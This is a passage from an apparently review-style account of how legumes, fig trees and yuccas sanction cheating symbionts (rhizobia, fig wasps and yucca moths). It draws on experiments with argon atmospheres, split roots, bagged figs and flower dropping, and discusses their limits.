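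Porter and colleagues also point out that argon imitates cheating imperfectly. Without nitrogen gas, nitrogenase still consumes energy, but produces hydrogen instead of ammonia. A real cheater would save that energy, so the 50 per cent figure probably overstates its losses. In the made-up example used for the models, a nodule receives 1 unit of carbon and spends 0.2 units on fixing, leaving 0.8 for growth. If a nodule in argon grows half as much, 0.4, and still spends 0.2, the plant must have cut its supply to 0.6. A real cheater would have all 0.6 for growth, 25 per cent less than a cooperator. The plant's response would still make cheating a losing strategy in this example. But if fixing used more than a third of a nodule's carbon, the same 50 per cent fall in argon would mean that a real cheater grew more than a cooperator.

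The number of bacteria in a nodule is also an imperfect measure of their reproductive success. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* recommends this count as probably the best guide to how many bacteria a nodule releases into the soil. But some rhizobia leave with a large store of a carbon-rich polymer called PHB, which lets them multiply up to threefold without other food. A strain that puts more of the plant's carbon into PHB and fixes less nitrogen could therefore reproduce more than its count suggests. Plants may respond to this kind of cheating too. Porter and colleagues describe a bean symbiont that supplied more nitrogen and had nodules about twice as large after it lost the ability to make PHB.

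### Partial cheating

Westhoek, Clark and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional sanctioning in a legume-Rhizobium mutualism* that strains that fix no nitrogen are rare in fields and strains that fix an intermediate amount are common, so an experiment that compares only full fixation with none misses the usual case. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) adjusted the concentration of nitrogen gas so that the bacteria fixed about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of their potential. Bacteria that fixed less nitrogen had lower fitness, and the researchers concluded that the strength of sanctions varies with the amount of nitrogen a nodule supplies.

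A correlation across five levels can't easily distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop at one of them. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* proposes testing this more directly by gradually lowering the nitrogen gas around one nodule while monitoring the oxygen carried by its leghaemoglobin. The nitrogen level at which the oxygen began to fall would be the plant's threshold for sanctions.

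Experiments that varied the bacterial strain instead of the gas have found sanctions less consistently against strains that are only moderately poor at fixing nitrogen. One reason may be that a plant's response to such a strain depends on what else lives on its roots.

Westhoek and colleagues first modelled how a plant should treat a strain that fixes an intermediate amount of nitrogen, then tested the predictions on peas. Their intermediate strain was a mutant of a good one, nearly identical to it except that it made less of a protein that switches on nitrogen fixation. When the mutant shared a plant only with a strain that fixed nothing, its nodules were large and healthy. When it shared a plant with its parent strain, its nodules were small, and they were white because they lacked leghaemoglobin. The carbon supply to these nodules fell before any difference in size appeared, so their small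 size did not cause the shortage. At later stages they contained fewer living bacteria than nodules of the same strain that the plant had not sanctioned.

Biologists call this conditional sanctioning. If a nodule's treatment depended only on its own nitrogen output, the middling strain would have fared the same beside either rival. If it depended only on the plant's overall nitrogen level, the plant would have treated every nodule alike. Westhoek and colleagues concluded that the plant most likely compares a local signal of the nodule's output with a signal from the whole plant.

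In 2026 Underwood and Poole tested how finely plants compare strains, using the same middling strain and a better mutant. They measured fixation at about 43 per cent of the parent's for the middling strain (about 30 per cent in the earlier work) and about 67 per cent for the better mutant. The table shows how sharing a plant affected the size of each strain's nodules.

| Strain | Sharing with | Nodule size compared with the strain alone |
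|---|---|---|
| 67 per cent fixer | Full fixer | Smaller |
| 67 per cent fixer | 43 per cent fixer | No significant difference |
| 43 per cent fixer | Full fixer | Smaller |
| 43 per cent fixer | 67 per cent fixer | Smaller |
| Full fixer | Either of the others | No significant difference |

In their split-root experiment, Underwood and Poole put a different strain on each half of the roots or both strains on both halves. The poorer strain's nodules were equally stunted either way, so a poor nodule gains nothing from being surrounded by other poor ones. The experiments can't show whether the plant compares nodules directly, because the results would be the same if each nodule had to meet a standard that varies with the whole plant's nitrogen and carbon status.

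*Managing Friends and Foes* reports nodule sizes consistent with West and colleagues' model, in which plants shift carbon to better nodules. On pea plants carrying only one strain, nodules were 21 per cent larger if the strain fixed nitrogen. When a plant carried both a fixing and a non-fixing strain, the fixing nodules grew 35 per cent larger than on single-strain plants and the non-fixing nodules 20 per cent smaller, so the fixing nodules were about twice the size of the non-fixing ones. Underwood and Poole found no such increase for their best strain. This might be because their poorer strains all fixed some nitrogen, or because they measured only the five largest nodules of each strain on a plant.

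### When the bacteria that fix nitrogen can't reproduce

When a soybean nodule breaks down, its bacteroids, the bacteria that have changed into the nitrogen-fixing form, can return to the soil and multiply, but those in peas and alfalfa can't. Some legumes flood the bacteria with peptides, short chains of amino acids, that resemble the antimicrobial ones used in defence. The bacteria then swell into a form that fixes nitrogen but never divides again. In peas and alfalfa, only the bacteria in a nodule that have not yet changed can found the next generation.

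Starving a bacterium that will never reproduce has no direct effect on the next generation. Sanctions can still work if they also harm the bacteria in the nodule that do reproduce, because a nodule usually starts from one or a few cells and most of its occupants therefore carry the same genes. In *Failure to fix nitrogen by non-reproductive symbiotic rhizobia triggers host sanctions* (2011), Oono, Anderson and Denison tested this by splitting each plant's roots and keeping half in air and half in a mix of argon and oxygen. In both species, sanctions reduced the fitness of the bacteria that could still reproduce.

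A later study of peas, *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this penalty takes time to appear. The researchers counted and measured individual cells from crushed nodules. After 28 days, nodules with a moderately effective strain contained fewer bacteroids if the plant also hosted a better strain. The bacteria that could reproduce were smaller, a sign of starvation, but just as numerous. Nodules with a strain that fixed no nitrogen contained far more reproductive bacteria than nodules with a good strain. Underwood and colleagues suggest that nitrogen fixation, or the change into bacteroids that precedes it, may hold back division in the rest of the nodule.

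Westhoek and colleagues had also found no drop in living bacteria at 28 days, but a steep drop by 56 days. The penalty to reproduction therefore depends on when nodules release their bacteria. A pea nodule that broke down after four weeks might release as many cheaters as cooperators, or more. In the results above, Underwood and Poole measured sanctions by nodule size at 28 days. Size is a good guide to how much carbon the plant supplied, but at that age it is a poor guide to how many bacteria will return to the soil.

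### Nodules that hold more than one strain

About a fifth of nodules contain more than one strain, both in fields and in laboratory experiments, and Porter and colleagues cite a study that found up to six strains in some nodules. A plant can deny oxygen to a whole nodule, but controlling the supply to each cell separately is much harder. A cheater that shares a nodule with a nitrogen-fixing strain might therefore escape punishment.

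Underwood and colleagues examined 21 pea nodules that each held both a good strain and a "cheater" that fixed no nitrogen. The two strains had about equal numbers of bacteroids. When a nodule started to deteriorate, the plant cells housing the good strain were as likely to burst as those housing the cheater. Mixed nodules had fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the good strain and more than nodules with only the cheater, as if they contained a middling strain. In peas, then, the good strain in a shared nodule is harmed by its neighbour's failure to fix nitrogen.

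Underwood and colleagues concluded that sharing a nodule isn't a very effective way for a cheater to avoid sanctions, but their counts leave some room for doubt. In shared nodules, the cheater had more reproductive bacteria than the good strain, and the total was about the same as in nodules with only the good strain. Their conclusion depends on these numbers falling later, as they did in sanctioned nodules with a single strain.

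Other legumes respond more precisely. In *Lotus* and *Acmispon* nodules that held both kinds of strain, only the cells with ineffective bacteria broke down early, and a study of *Mimosa pudica* found something similar. Peas would gain less from such precision, because killing the cells that house a cheater's bacteroids would leave its reproductive relatives elsewhere in the nodule unharmed. This can't fully explain why some legumes respond less precisely, because soybean bacteroids can reproduce, yet researchers also found no significant chemical difference between the regions holding each strain in shared soybean nodules.

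Sanctions may also vary in peas. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports that pea plants sanctioned bacteria within shared nodules, and that these sanctions weakened when aphids attacked the plant, while sanctions between nodules persisted. Measurements within shared nodules can depend heavily on the method. In an earlier experiment, *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* used stains to estimate how much of each shared nodule belonged to the fixing strain. The estimate was 31 per cent with one marker gene and 75 per cent with the other, so the staining could not be used to compare the strains' success.

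### What happens inside a sanctioned nodule

The most detailed account of the chemistry comes from barrel medick (*Medicago truncatula*), a small relative of alfalfa. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* compared normal nodules with nodules that had failed for different reasons. Some contained mutant bacteria without a working nitrogenase. Others contained normal bacteria in a mixture of argon and oxygen, and others came from plants given heavy doses of nitrogen fertiliser.

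The mutant and the argon treatment have different flaws, so an effect that appears in both is unlikely to come from either flaw. Bacteria in argon are genetically normal but still use energy on nitrogenase, while the mutant uses no energy on it but has a disrupted gene.

In both, the nodules lost their pink colour as leghaemoglobin levels fell. Levels of sugars and of succinate, a small organic acid that feeds the bacteria, also fell, although the drop in succinate was not significant in argon. Nodules with the mutant held starch in places where it normally disappears. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* interprets this as the plant storing carbon in its own cells instead of passing it to the bacteria. Starch could also build up because no nitrogen fixation is using it. Whether sanctions in general are automatic effects of this kind is a separate dispute.

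The study also measured thousands of proteins. A plant normally reduces its defences in a nodule to let the bacteria in. In the failed nodules, 117 plant proteins that are usually scarcer in nodules than in roots, many of them used in defence, became more abundant. Another 176 typical of nodules became scarcer, including the peptides that turn bacteria into bacteroids. Proteins associated with the ageing and breakdown of nodules increased. Many of the bacteria were still alive, but they had stopped developing and were making more of the proteins they use when living freely in soil.

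Before the barrel medick study, Porter and colleagues called the role of immunity in sanctions unresolved. In the cases they reviewed, immune reactions depended on the strain and not on how much nitrogen it fixed, so a non-fixing mutant that kept its parent's chemical signals could avoid them. The barrel medick results weaken this argument against a role for immunity, because defence proteins increased even when argon stopped a normal strain from fixing. But the results don't show that the defences damage the nodule. Defence proteins may rise because the nodule is already breaking down, as Porter and colleagues thought possible.

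Both the mutant and the argon treatment also led plants to form more nodules than normal, apparently because a plant that gets no nitrogen does not switch off nodule formation as it usually would. When a plant has no good strain available, a cheater can therefore make up for some of its loss in each nodule by occupying more nodules.

Biologists still don't know how a plant detects a nodule's output. The amino acids glutamine and asparagine, which plants make from newly fixed nitrogen, are plausible signals. In barrel medick, both were scarce in nodules that fixed nothing and abundant in nodules from fertilised plants. Underwood and Poole suggest that the hormone abscisic acid might carry information about the whole plant's status to each nodule, and propose testing this with a pea mutant that can't make the hormone. If the mutant sanctioned poor strains as well as normal peas do, the idea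 would be wrong.

### Nitrogen fertiliser

A plant that takes up plenty of nitrogen from the soil gets less from its bacteria. West and colleagues' models and Akçay and Simms's differ on how much this affects the evolution of cooperation, and experiments on whether fertiliser changes sanctions have also given conflicting results.

In the 2006 soybean experiment, Kiers and colleagues found that adding nitrate made sanctions more severe. Regus, Gano and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus*, expected the opposite, reasoning that if sanctions use up some of the plant's resources, a plant that hardly needs its bacteria should stop imposing them. They tested *Lotus strigosus*, a wild Californian legume, with four strains from the same site. Three increased shoot growth between about two and five times, and the fourth gave no benefit. They put each beneficial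 strain on the same plants as the ineffective one, and gave the plants either no nitrogen or enough nitrate to maximise their growth without any bacteria.

The good strain had higher fitness than the useless one in 11 of 12 combinations of strain, fertiliser and season, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Fertiliser had no detectable effect on this advantage. In the autumn experiment, fertilised plants gained no net growth from their bacteria but still favoured the better strains. However, the counts come from only four plants in each combination, so Regus and colleagues could have missed a moderate reduction in the advantage.

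*Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* found the opposite in a related species, *Lotus japonicus*. The experiment compared a nitrogen-fixing strain with a nearly identical mutant that fixed none. With added nitrogen, the plants stopped treating the two differently and invested less in both. The paper argues that this still protects the plant, since a plant that feeds no bacteria can't lose much to cheaters. The barrel medick results fit this argument, because heavy fertiliser made normal nodules lose leghaemoglobin and gain defence proteins, much as the failure to fix nitrogen did.

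Differences between strains may explain part of the conflict. The strains in the *Lotus strigosus* experiment differed in more than nitrogen fixation, so the better ones may have had an advantage that did not depend on the plant's need for nitrogen. Regus and colleagues had evidence against this, since the useless strain formed more nodules than the good strains when each was alone on a plant. The dose of fertiliser may also matter. A little extra nitrogen could strengthen sanctions by making it easier for a plant to do without its worst nodules, while a large amount would let it do without any nodules. The soybean and *Lotus japonicus* results would then both be right, but nobody has shown this by testing a range of doses on one species.

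None of these experiments followed the bacteria for many generations, so they can't show which of the two models is right. If a fertilised plant feeds cooperative and cheating strains equally poorly, the cheaters are no longer at a disadvantage, but few bacteria of either kind multiply. The effect on a soil population would then depend on how much of its growth still happens on unfertilised plants. In a conference paper, Oono (2017) warned that environmental change could weaken sanctions by altering how much nitrogen plants need and how much the soil supplies.

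### From pots to fields

The pea experiments used sterilised sand and vermiculite, a nutrient solution without nitrogen, and one or two strains. Field soil contains many strains in unequal numbers and already has some nitrogen. Researchers also tend to harvest plants while they are still growing, and to judge a strain's value by how large a plant grows with that strain alone. Porter and colleagues say it is not yet known how well this predicts the plant's reproductive success in natural conditions with many strains. Most of the work they review comes from a few well-studied hosts, and they warn against treating the results as universal, especially since many tropical legumes have received little attention.

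The range of strains matters because sanctions are conditional. An experiment with two strains in equal numbers shows that the plant can discriminate between them, but gives little idea of how severe the penalty will be where the best strain is rare.

The burden that choosing partners places on the host matters in Foster and Kokko's model, but there are few data on it for legumes. Porter and colleagues cite one study in which the ability to tell good rhizobia from bad placed no detectable burden on the host, but they add that a plant could still lose by shutting down too many nodules. Sanctions don't fully protect the plant either. In several experiments, legumes that hosted both a good and a poor strain had lower fitness than those with only the good one, though other work found no such loss.

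An experiment on barrel medick by Batstone and colleagues, published in 2020, provides evidence that plants change the bacterial population, not just the bacteria in one nodule. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) reports that the more beneficial of the starting strains increased rapidly with all five plant lines, including the less choosy ones. Better strains were also more successful at forming nodules, so the increase can't be credited to sanctions alone, because partner choice would produce the same trend.

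The experiments also tested only one side of the partnership. Researchers lowered the nitrogen that bacteria delivered, by changing the gas or the genes, and measured how the plant responded. They didn't lower the carbon that a plant delivered to see whether its bacteria held back nitrogen. The results are strong evidence that legumes can penalize a nodule that supplies too little nitrogen, without first identifying the strain inside. They don't show whether bacteria can do anything similar to the plant, which is where West and colleagues disagree with Akçay and Simms.

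## Field studies of figs and yuccas

Biologists can test a fig tree much as they test a legume, by preventing the symbiont from doing its part and then counting how many offspring it has. They do this on wild trees, with some wasps that carry pollen and some that don't. The yucca studies mostly compare the flowers a plant keeps with the flowers it drops. In yuccas the main conflict is over eggs, because even a moth that pollinates well can lay more than is good for the plant.

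### Wasps with and without pollen

Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, studied six fig species near the Panama Canal, four with active pollinators and two with passive ones. Each experiment needed two trees of the same species, one with wasps about to emerge and one with figs about to open. The researchers surveyed several hundred trees to find such pairs. They tied mesh bags over the twigs of the tree with unopened figs to keep wild wasps out.

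To get wasps without pollen, Jandér and Herre opened ripe figs from another tree and removed all the male flowers before the female wasps had left the flowers they grew in. Control wasps emerged normally from untouched figs. They put one wasp into each bagged fig, with or without pollen at random, and closed the bags again to keep out parasites. They collected the figs that dropped over the following weeks, then picked the rest just before the new wasps emerged and counted the wasps and seeds inside. The seed counts showed whether the treatment had worked, since a fig entered by a wasp without pollen should have almost no seeds.

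They then calculated the fitness of a wasp without pollen relative to one with pollen:

relative fitness = (relative chance that the tree keeps the fig) × (relative number of offspring in a fig it keeps)

Sanction strength is 1 minus the relative fitness of wasps that don't pollinate. For example, if a tree is half as likely to keep an unpollinated fig as a pollinated one, and the unpollinated figs it keeps produce 60 per cent as many wasps, relative fitness is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and sanction strength is 0.7.

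All four actively pollinated species imposed a penalty on wasps that carried no pollen, but its size varied greatly. In *Ficus citrifolia*, an unpollinated fig was 2.8 per cent as likely to mature as a pollinated one, and it produced 4.9 per cent as many wasps if it did. A wasp without pollen therefore left about 0.1 per cent as many offspring as a pollinator. In *Ficus popenoei*, such a wasp left 67 per cent as many. The two passively pollinated species, *Ficus maxima* and *Ficus insipida*, dropped unpollinated figs no more often than pollinated ones, and their unpollinated figs produced as many wasps as their pollinated figs.

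Opening figs and removing flowers might have harmed the wasps, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced the number of eggs a wasp carried or could lay. The same handling also did not reduce the number of offspring in the passive species. Later dissections of figs from one *Ficus nymphaeifolia* tree showed that most of the losses occurred during larval development. Larvae began to develop in about 170 flowers per unpollinated fig and 190 per pollinated fig, but only 9 per cent reached adulthood in the unpollinated figs, against 82 per cent in the pollinated ones.

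The experiment measures the penalty for cheating but not the gain. Active pollinators spend 2 to 5 per cent of their time inside a fig on placing pollen, and a natural cheat might use that time to lay more eggs. A wasp whose pollen the researchers removed might not save that time. Nobody has measured how much a natural cheat gains, if anything.

Passive pollination doesn't seem to need a penalty, because the wasps spend no effort on it and can't easily avoid picking up pollen. Instead, the tree has to make far more pollen. Passively pollinated species have 25 to 100 male flowers for every 100 female flowers, while actively pollinated species have only 1 to 15. A tree with active pollinators can make less pollen, but it depends on the wasps' behaviour, which can go wrong at several steps.

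### Smaller daughters

Counting offspring does not measure their quality. In *Fitness reduction for uncooperative fig wasps through reduced offspring size*, Jandér, Dafoe and Herre (2016) weighed daughters from these experiments. In three of the four actively pollinated species, daughters from unpollinated figs weighed 50 to 80 per cent as much as daughters from pollinated ones. In *F. popenoei* the difference was small and not statistically significant.

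To estimate what size is worth to a wasp, the researchers measured the heads of more than 9,000 wild wasps. Some were emerging from the figs where they had grown up, and the others had already flown to another tree and entered a fig. In all four species, the wasps that had entered a new fig were larger on average. Bayes' theorem converts this difference into a wasp's chance of success at a given size:

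P(success | size) = P(size | success) × P(success) / P(size)

Only 0.3 to 1.2 per cent of emerging female wasps reach and enter a new fig. Undersized daughters were about 20 per cent as likely as normal daughters to do so in *F. nymphaeifolia*, 65 per cent as likely in *F. obtusifolia*, 75 per cent in *F. citrifolia* and 94 per cent in *F. popenoei*. In *F. nymphaeifolia*, a wasp without pollen had only 16 per cent of the normal number of offspring. If each daughter also has a fifth of the normal chance of entering a new fig, the mother's relative fitness falls to about 3 per cent.

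The figure for *F. citrifolia* is less certain, because the average head size of its undersized daughters was well below the range plotted for wild wasps. The method may also understate the penalty, since larger wasps probably lay more eggs once inside a fig. In the passive species *F. maxima*, daughters from unpollinated figs weighed about 90 per cent of normal. That result comes from a single tree, but it suggests that passively pollinated figs may differ from actively pollinated ones only in degree.

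### Weak penalties and wild cheats

If sanctions keep wasps pollinating, cheats should be more common where sanctions are weak. To test this, Jandér and Herre caught wild wasps, mostly on sticky traps as they arrived at trees with open figs, and looked for pollen on them under a microscope. All 2,151 passive pollinators carried pollen, but every actively pollinating species included some wasps that carried none. These wasps were members of the pollinating species, not of the separate parasitic species that live in many figs.

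The table gives the results for the four actively pollinated species. The penalty includes dropped figs and lost offspring, but not reduced size. The fourth column multiplies the penalty by the proportion of wasps that are alone in their fig, which is roughly what an average cheat would lose if she escaped the penalty whenever she shared a fig.

| Fig species | Penalty for a lone wasp without pollen | Wasps alone in their fig | Average penalty if company protects | Wild wasps without pollen |
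|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | 99.9% | 52% | 52% | 0.3% |
| *F. nymphaeifolia* | 84% | 24% | 20% | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 56% | 71% | 40% | 1.0% |
| *F. popenoei* | 33% | 7% | 2% | 5.0% |

The proportion of wasps without pollen fell as the penalty rose, with a correlation of −0.996 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was almost as strong after the researchers allowed for how closely the wasp species are related. But the comparison covers only four species, and *F. popenoei* accounts for much of the pattern. The other three did not differ significantly from one another in the proportion of wasps without pollen.

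A fifth species, *Ficus perforata*, has since shown the same pattern. Its sanction strength was 0.41 in an experiment on two trees, reported in 2021, and 1.9 per cent of 597 wild wasps carried no pollen. Both figures lie between those for *F. popenoei* and *F. obtusifolia*. Across the five species, the correlation between sanction strength and the proportion of pollen-free wasps was −0.977.

One *F. perforata* tree bears about 30,000 tiny figs, and usually only one wasp enters each, so the tree should easily separate good figs from bad and lose little by dropping one. Surprisingly, its sanctions were weaker than most. Across the five species, neither fig size nor the number of wasps per fig predicted sanction strength. One possible reason for the weak sanctions in *F. perforata* is that trees at the site often go short of pollinators and lose whole crops, so they may do better to keep poorly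 pollinated figs. If so, a shortage of partners weakens the host's response, as in the exit models, where a victim that can't easily find another partner puts up with more.

The average penalties in the table fit the pattern less well than the raw ones. An average cheat loses less in *F. nymphaeifolia* than in *F. obtusifolia*, yet cheats are rarer in *F. nymphaeifolia*. In *F. perforata*, where most wasps are alone, the average penalty should be close to 40 per cent, about the same as in *F. obtusifolia*, but cheats are nearly twice as common. If natural selection depends on the penalty that wasps actually suffer, the average penalties should fit better. Five species are too few to tell whether this is chance.

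It is also unclear whether daughters inherit the tendency to carry no pollen. Sanctions can make cheats rarer over generations only if they do. If some wasps fail to collect pollen by accident, the correlation needs another explanation.

Some wasp species have stopped pollinating. One of them, which evolved from a pollinating lineage, lives in a population of *Ficus microcarpa* in Yunnan, south-west China, that showed no sanctions. An earlier experiment on *F. microcarpa* had found about half as many offspring in unpollinated figs as in pollinated ones, so sanctions may differ between populations of the same species. Similar non-pollinating wasps live in *Ficus sycomorus* and *Ficus altissima*, and Jandér and Herre predicted that sanctions in those species would be weak.

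### Several wasps in one fig

A tree that drops a fig or sends it fewer nutrients affects every wasp inside. In some species, several wasps lay eggs in most figs, so it matters whether the tree can treat individual flowers differently. Experiments with a single wasp per fig can't settle this, because every larva in the fig has the same mother.

Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, put two wasps into each fig of *F. nymphaeifolia*, 5 to 10 minutes apart. In some figs both wasps carried pollen, in some neither did, and in some only one did. In the 28 figs where only one carried pollen, they used genetic markers to assign about 20 daughters and 20 sons per fig to their mothers. If the tree penalised individual flowers, the wasp without pollen would have fewer or smaller offspring than the other wasp.

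When a wasp without pollen shared a fig with a pollinator, she produced on average at least half of the offspring, and hers were no smaller. These wasps also had many more offspring than wasps without pollen that shared a fig with each other. The penalty therefore falls on the whole fig, and a cheat can avoid it by sharing a fig with a pollinator. This result also counts against the idea that larvae in unpollinated figs die because they need a fertilised flower to feed on, since the cheat's offspring would then have suffered even beside a pollinator's.

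The evidence is less clear on whether one pollinator fully protects a fig. On the tree with more experimental figs, a second pollinator made no significant difference to the number of offspring per pollinating wasp. On the other tree, pollinators did better beside another pollinator than beside a cheat, but only a few of its figs were within reach.

Free-riding of this kind tends to limit its own spread. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that exactly two wasps enter every fig at random, that wasps in a fig without any pollen lose 80 per cent of their offspring, and that skipping pollination raises a wasp's output by 4 per cent. When cheats are rare, nearly every cheat has a pollinating companion and gains 4 per cent, so cheats spread. Once they make up 5 per cent of wasps, one cheat in 20 shares a fig with another cheat. The average loss per cheat is then 80 per cent of 5 per cent, or 4 per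 cent, which cancels the gain, so cheats stop spreading at about that point. If the tendency to cheat is heritable, this would explain why a few wasps without pollen persist even where sanctions on a lone cheat are severe. In *F. nymphaeifolia*, 76 per cent of wasps share a fig, and in *F. popenoei* 93 per cent do.

Wang, Dunn and Sun (2014), in *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism*, put one, three, five, seven or nine wasps into figs of *Ficus racemosa*. In each fig, either all the wasps carried pollen or none did. The tree dropped about 60 per cent of figs that held a single wasp without pollen. It dropped fewer as the number of wasps rose, and none that held seven or more, with or without pollen. Whether the tree drops a fig therefore depends partly on how many wasps are inside.

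The overall penalty for cheating nevertheless grew with the number of cheats in a fig. In the figs that the tree kept, offspring per wasp fell as the number of wasps rose, and it fell faster when the wasps brought no pollen. Most of the extra deaths were among daughters, which reduces what cheats gain by adjusting the sex ratio of their broods but also leaves the tree with fewer wasps to carry its pollen.

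In a second experiment, the same researchers put one wasp without pollen into a fig and, 24 hours later, added seven with pollen whose egg-laying organs they had removed. The first wasp's larvae died more often than larvae in figs pollinated from the start, but less often than those in figs that never received pollen. The penalty thus seems to begin soon after a wasp lays her eggs, and late pollination only partly reverses it.

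### Yuccas that drop flowers

Pellmyr and Huth reported in 1994 that when yuccas dropped surplus flowers, they were less likely to keep those that held many moth eggs or had received little pollen. Moths that overused a flower or pollinated it badly therefore lost more of their offspring. Random dropping would also kill many eggs, but it wouldn't penalise moths for laying too many.

The plant probably responds to damaged ovules, the structures that become seeds, rather than to the eggs themselves. *Understanding stability in mutualisms* (Segraves 2003) describes how the female moth *Tegeticula yuccasella* lays her eggs beside the ovules of *Yucca filamentosa*. This often wounds ovules, which die quickly, and yuccas tend to drop flowers with many damaged ovules. Damage is only a rough guide to the number of eggs. Segraves dissected flowers and found that *T. yuccasella* had laid an egg in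 only about 45 per cent of the places where it had pierced the flower.

Other yuccas and moths have given weaker evidence of selective dropping. Addicott and Bao (1999) looked for it within the flower clusters of three moth–yucca systems and found it in one. The most detailed figures come from Shapiro and Addicott's (2004) *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms*, a study of *Yucca kanabensis* and the moth *Tegeticula altiplanella*. Flower dropping killed 95.5 per cent of the moths' eggs, but 93.9 per cent would have died anyway, simply because the plant had the resources to turn only a few of the visited flowers into fruit.

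Of every 1,000 eggs, 939 die because the plant can't support most of its flowers. Another 16 die because the plant tends to keep flowers with fewer eggs, leaving 45. Selective dropping thus kills about a quarter of the 61 eggs that would have survived random dropping. The headline figure of 95.5 per cent includes both kinds of loss, so it greatly overstates the effect of selection.

The proportion of eggs killed also did not increase on plants where moths had laid more eggs per flower. This matters for whether the plant can control moth numbers, because a fixed death rate lowers them but doesn't rise when they do. Shapiro and Addicott calculated that even a plant that always kept the flowers with the fewest eggs would not have killed a larger share of eggs where flowers held more of them. If moths have laid many eggs in all of a yucca's flowers, the plant must keep some of those flowers or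 produce no fruit, much as a pea plant with mostly poor nodules has few good ones to favour.

Yuccas could penalise moths that overuse them without controlling moth numbers, since a moth that lays more eggs than others on the same plant could lose more of them even if the overall death rate never changes. Shapiro and Addicott's results are stronger evidence against control of moth numbers than against this penalty. But they also found that the number of times moths had pierced a flower poorly predicted how many larvae later fed on the seeds, and that the number of ovules damaged varied a good deal for a given number of piercings. A penalty so loosely tied to overuse gives moths only a weak reason to hold back.

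### A moth that leaves little damage

*Tegeticula cassandra* also pollinates *Yucca filamentosa*, in Florida and Georgia, but lays its eggs less than a millimetre below the surface at the base of the style, the stalk that joins the ovary to the stigma. Laying them there damages no ovules, so the plant doesn't selectively drop flowers with many of these eggs. The moth lays an average of 6.7 eggs per flower, compared with 2.9 for *T. yuccasella*.

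Even so, only 5 to 11 per cent of its eggs produce larvae that leave the fruit. Segraves suspected that the eggs dried out, since they lie near the surface and the style withers within about a week. She counted the egg-laying scars on newly opened flowers, then covered some with coarse mesh bags and some with fine ones, and left others uncovered. The bags made the air around the flowers slightly more humid. She also put sticky rings around the stalks of half the plants to keep ants away. After 30 to 35 days, she collected the fruit and counted the larvae.

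The bags raised the survival of *T. cassandra* to about 27 per cent but made no difference to *T. yuccasella*, whose eggs lie deep inside the ovary. Keeping ants away had no effect on either. Segraves concluded that the deaths were most probably due to drying out, and that the climate, not the plant, may limit how much the moth takes.

These deaths roughly halve the plant's seed loss. Each *T. cassandra* larva eats about 15 per cent of the seeds in a fruit. At the usual survival rate, a plant loses 20 to 22 per cent of its seeds. At least 40 per cent of the eggs hatch, and if all of those larvae survived, the plant would lose about 40 per cent of its seeds.

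But the bags also kept out insects. In a later field experiment, Segraves (2007) found that a flower-eating beetle, *Hymenorus densus*, eats yucca moth eggs at a rate that matches the moths' usual death rate. Some of the benefit of the bags in the first experiment could therefore have come from keeping beetles away. Under either explanation, the plant does not control the main check on the moth.

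Laying eggs near the surface evolved later than laying them through the ovary wall, and Segraves notes that it may be an adaptation to avoid the plant's selective dropping of flowers. Where both kinds of moth use the same plants, dropping may help the kind that the plant can't detect. Addicott and Csotonyi (2001), in *Competition between mutualists*, found that flowers with eggs laid through the ovary wall were more likely to drop when the plant's other flowers held only eggs of the competing kind of moth. The moths compete for the few flowers that will become fruit, so the plant's response puts the species whose damage it can detect at a disadvantage.

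### What the plant can detect, and where it can act

A plant can use the same part to sanction symbionts precisely or only roughly, depending on how many symbionts live in that part and what trace they leave.

| Partnership | What the plant responds to | Where it acts | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figs with active pollinators | Missing pollen and, in *F. racemosa*, the number of wasps | The whole fig, which it drops or supplies less | A wasp without pollen that shares a fig with a pollinator |
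| Figs with passive pollinators | Little or no response to missing pollen | – | Little, since wasps can hardly avoid carrying pollen |
| Yuccas with moths that pierce the ovary | Damaged ovules and too little pollen | The whole flower, which it keeps or drops | Eggs laid with little damage |
| Yuccas with *T. cassandra* | No known response to the number of eggs | – | Probably most overuse by this moth |

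A fig tree has two advantages over a yucca in enforcing cooperation. It can give a fig fewer resources without dropping it, which penalizes the wasps inside without killing the whole brood. It also only has to detect missing pollination, whereas a yucca has to detect overuse by its moths. The yucca relies on wounded ovules as a sign of overuse, but these wounds are a side effect of how one group of moths lays its eggs. A moth that lays its eggs differently can still take as many seeds, and the harm appears only after the plant has kept the fruit, when the larvae eat the seeds.

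Still, according to Jandér, Dafoe and Herre, some parasitic wasps that lay their eggs from outside the fig seem able to draw in enough resources for their larvae and keep the tree from dropping the fig, whether or not it has pollen. They may do this by making the flowers swell into unusually large growths around the larvae. A symbiont can therefore still exploit a host that responds to shortfalls by interfering with the signal that triggers the response.

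Peas have the same problem with nodules that hold more than one strain. In all three partnerships, the plant cannot direct a penalty at anything smaller than the smallest part it can cut off.

### What experiments on wild plants add

A laboratory experiment can show that a host can penalise a poor partner. Fieldwork also shows how often a cheat would incur that penalty. *F. nymphaeifolia* severely penalises a lone wasp without pollen, but only a count of the dead wasps in wild figs shows that three-quarters of wasps aren't alone. Sampling wild populations is also the only way to measure how common cheats are in the wild.

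Field experiments also show which limits on a symbiont come from something other than its host. In a greenhouse without beetles or dry winds, *T. cassandra* might well take far more seeds, and the partnership would look about to break down, though it doesn't in the wild. A study that recorded only the deaths of moth eggs in dropped flowers would overstate the yucca's enforcement, because most of those flowers would have dropped even without eggs.

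The mesh bags in these experiments have side effects. Segraves showed that a bag alone can more than double the survival of a moth's eggs. The fig experiments used the same bags for wasps with and without pollen, so the comparison is fair. But the bags kept out parasitic wasps, so an unpollinated fig in the open might do better or worse than the experiments suggest.

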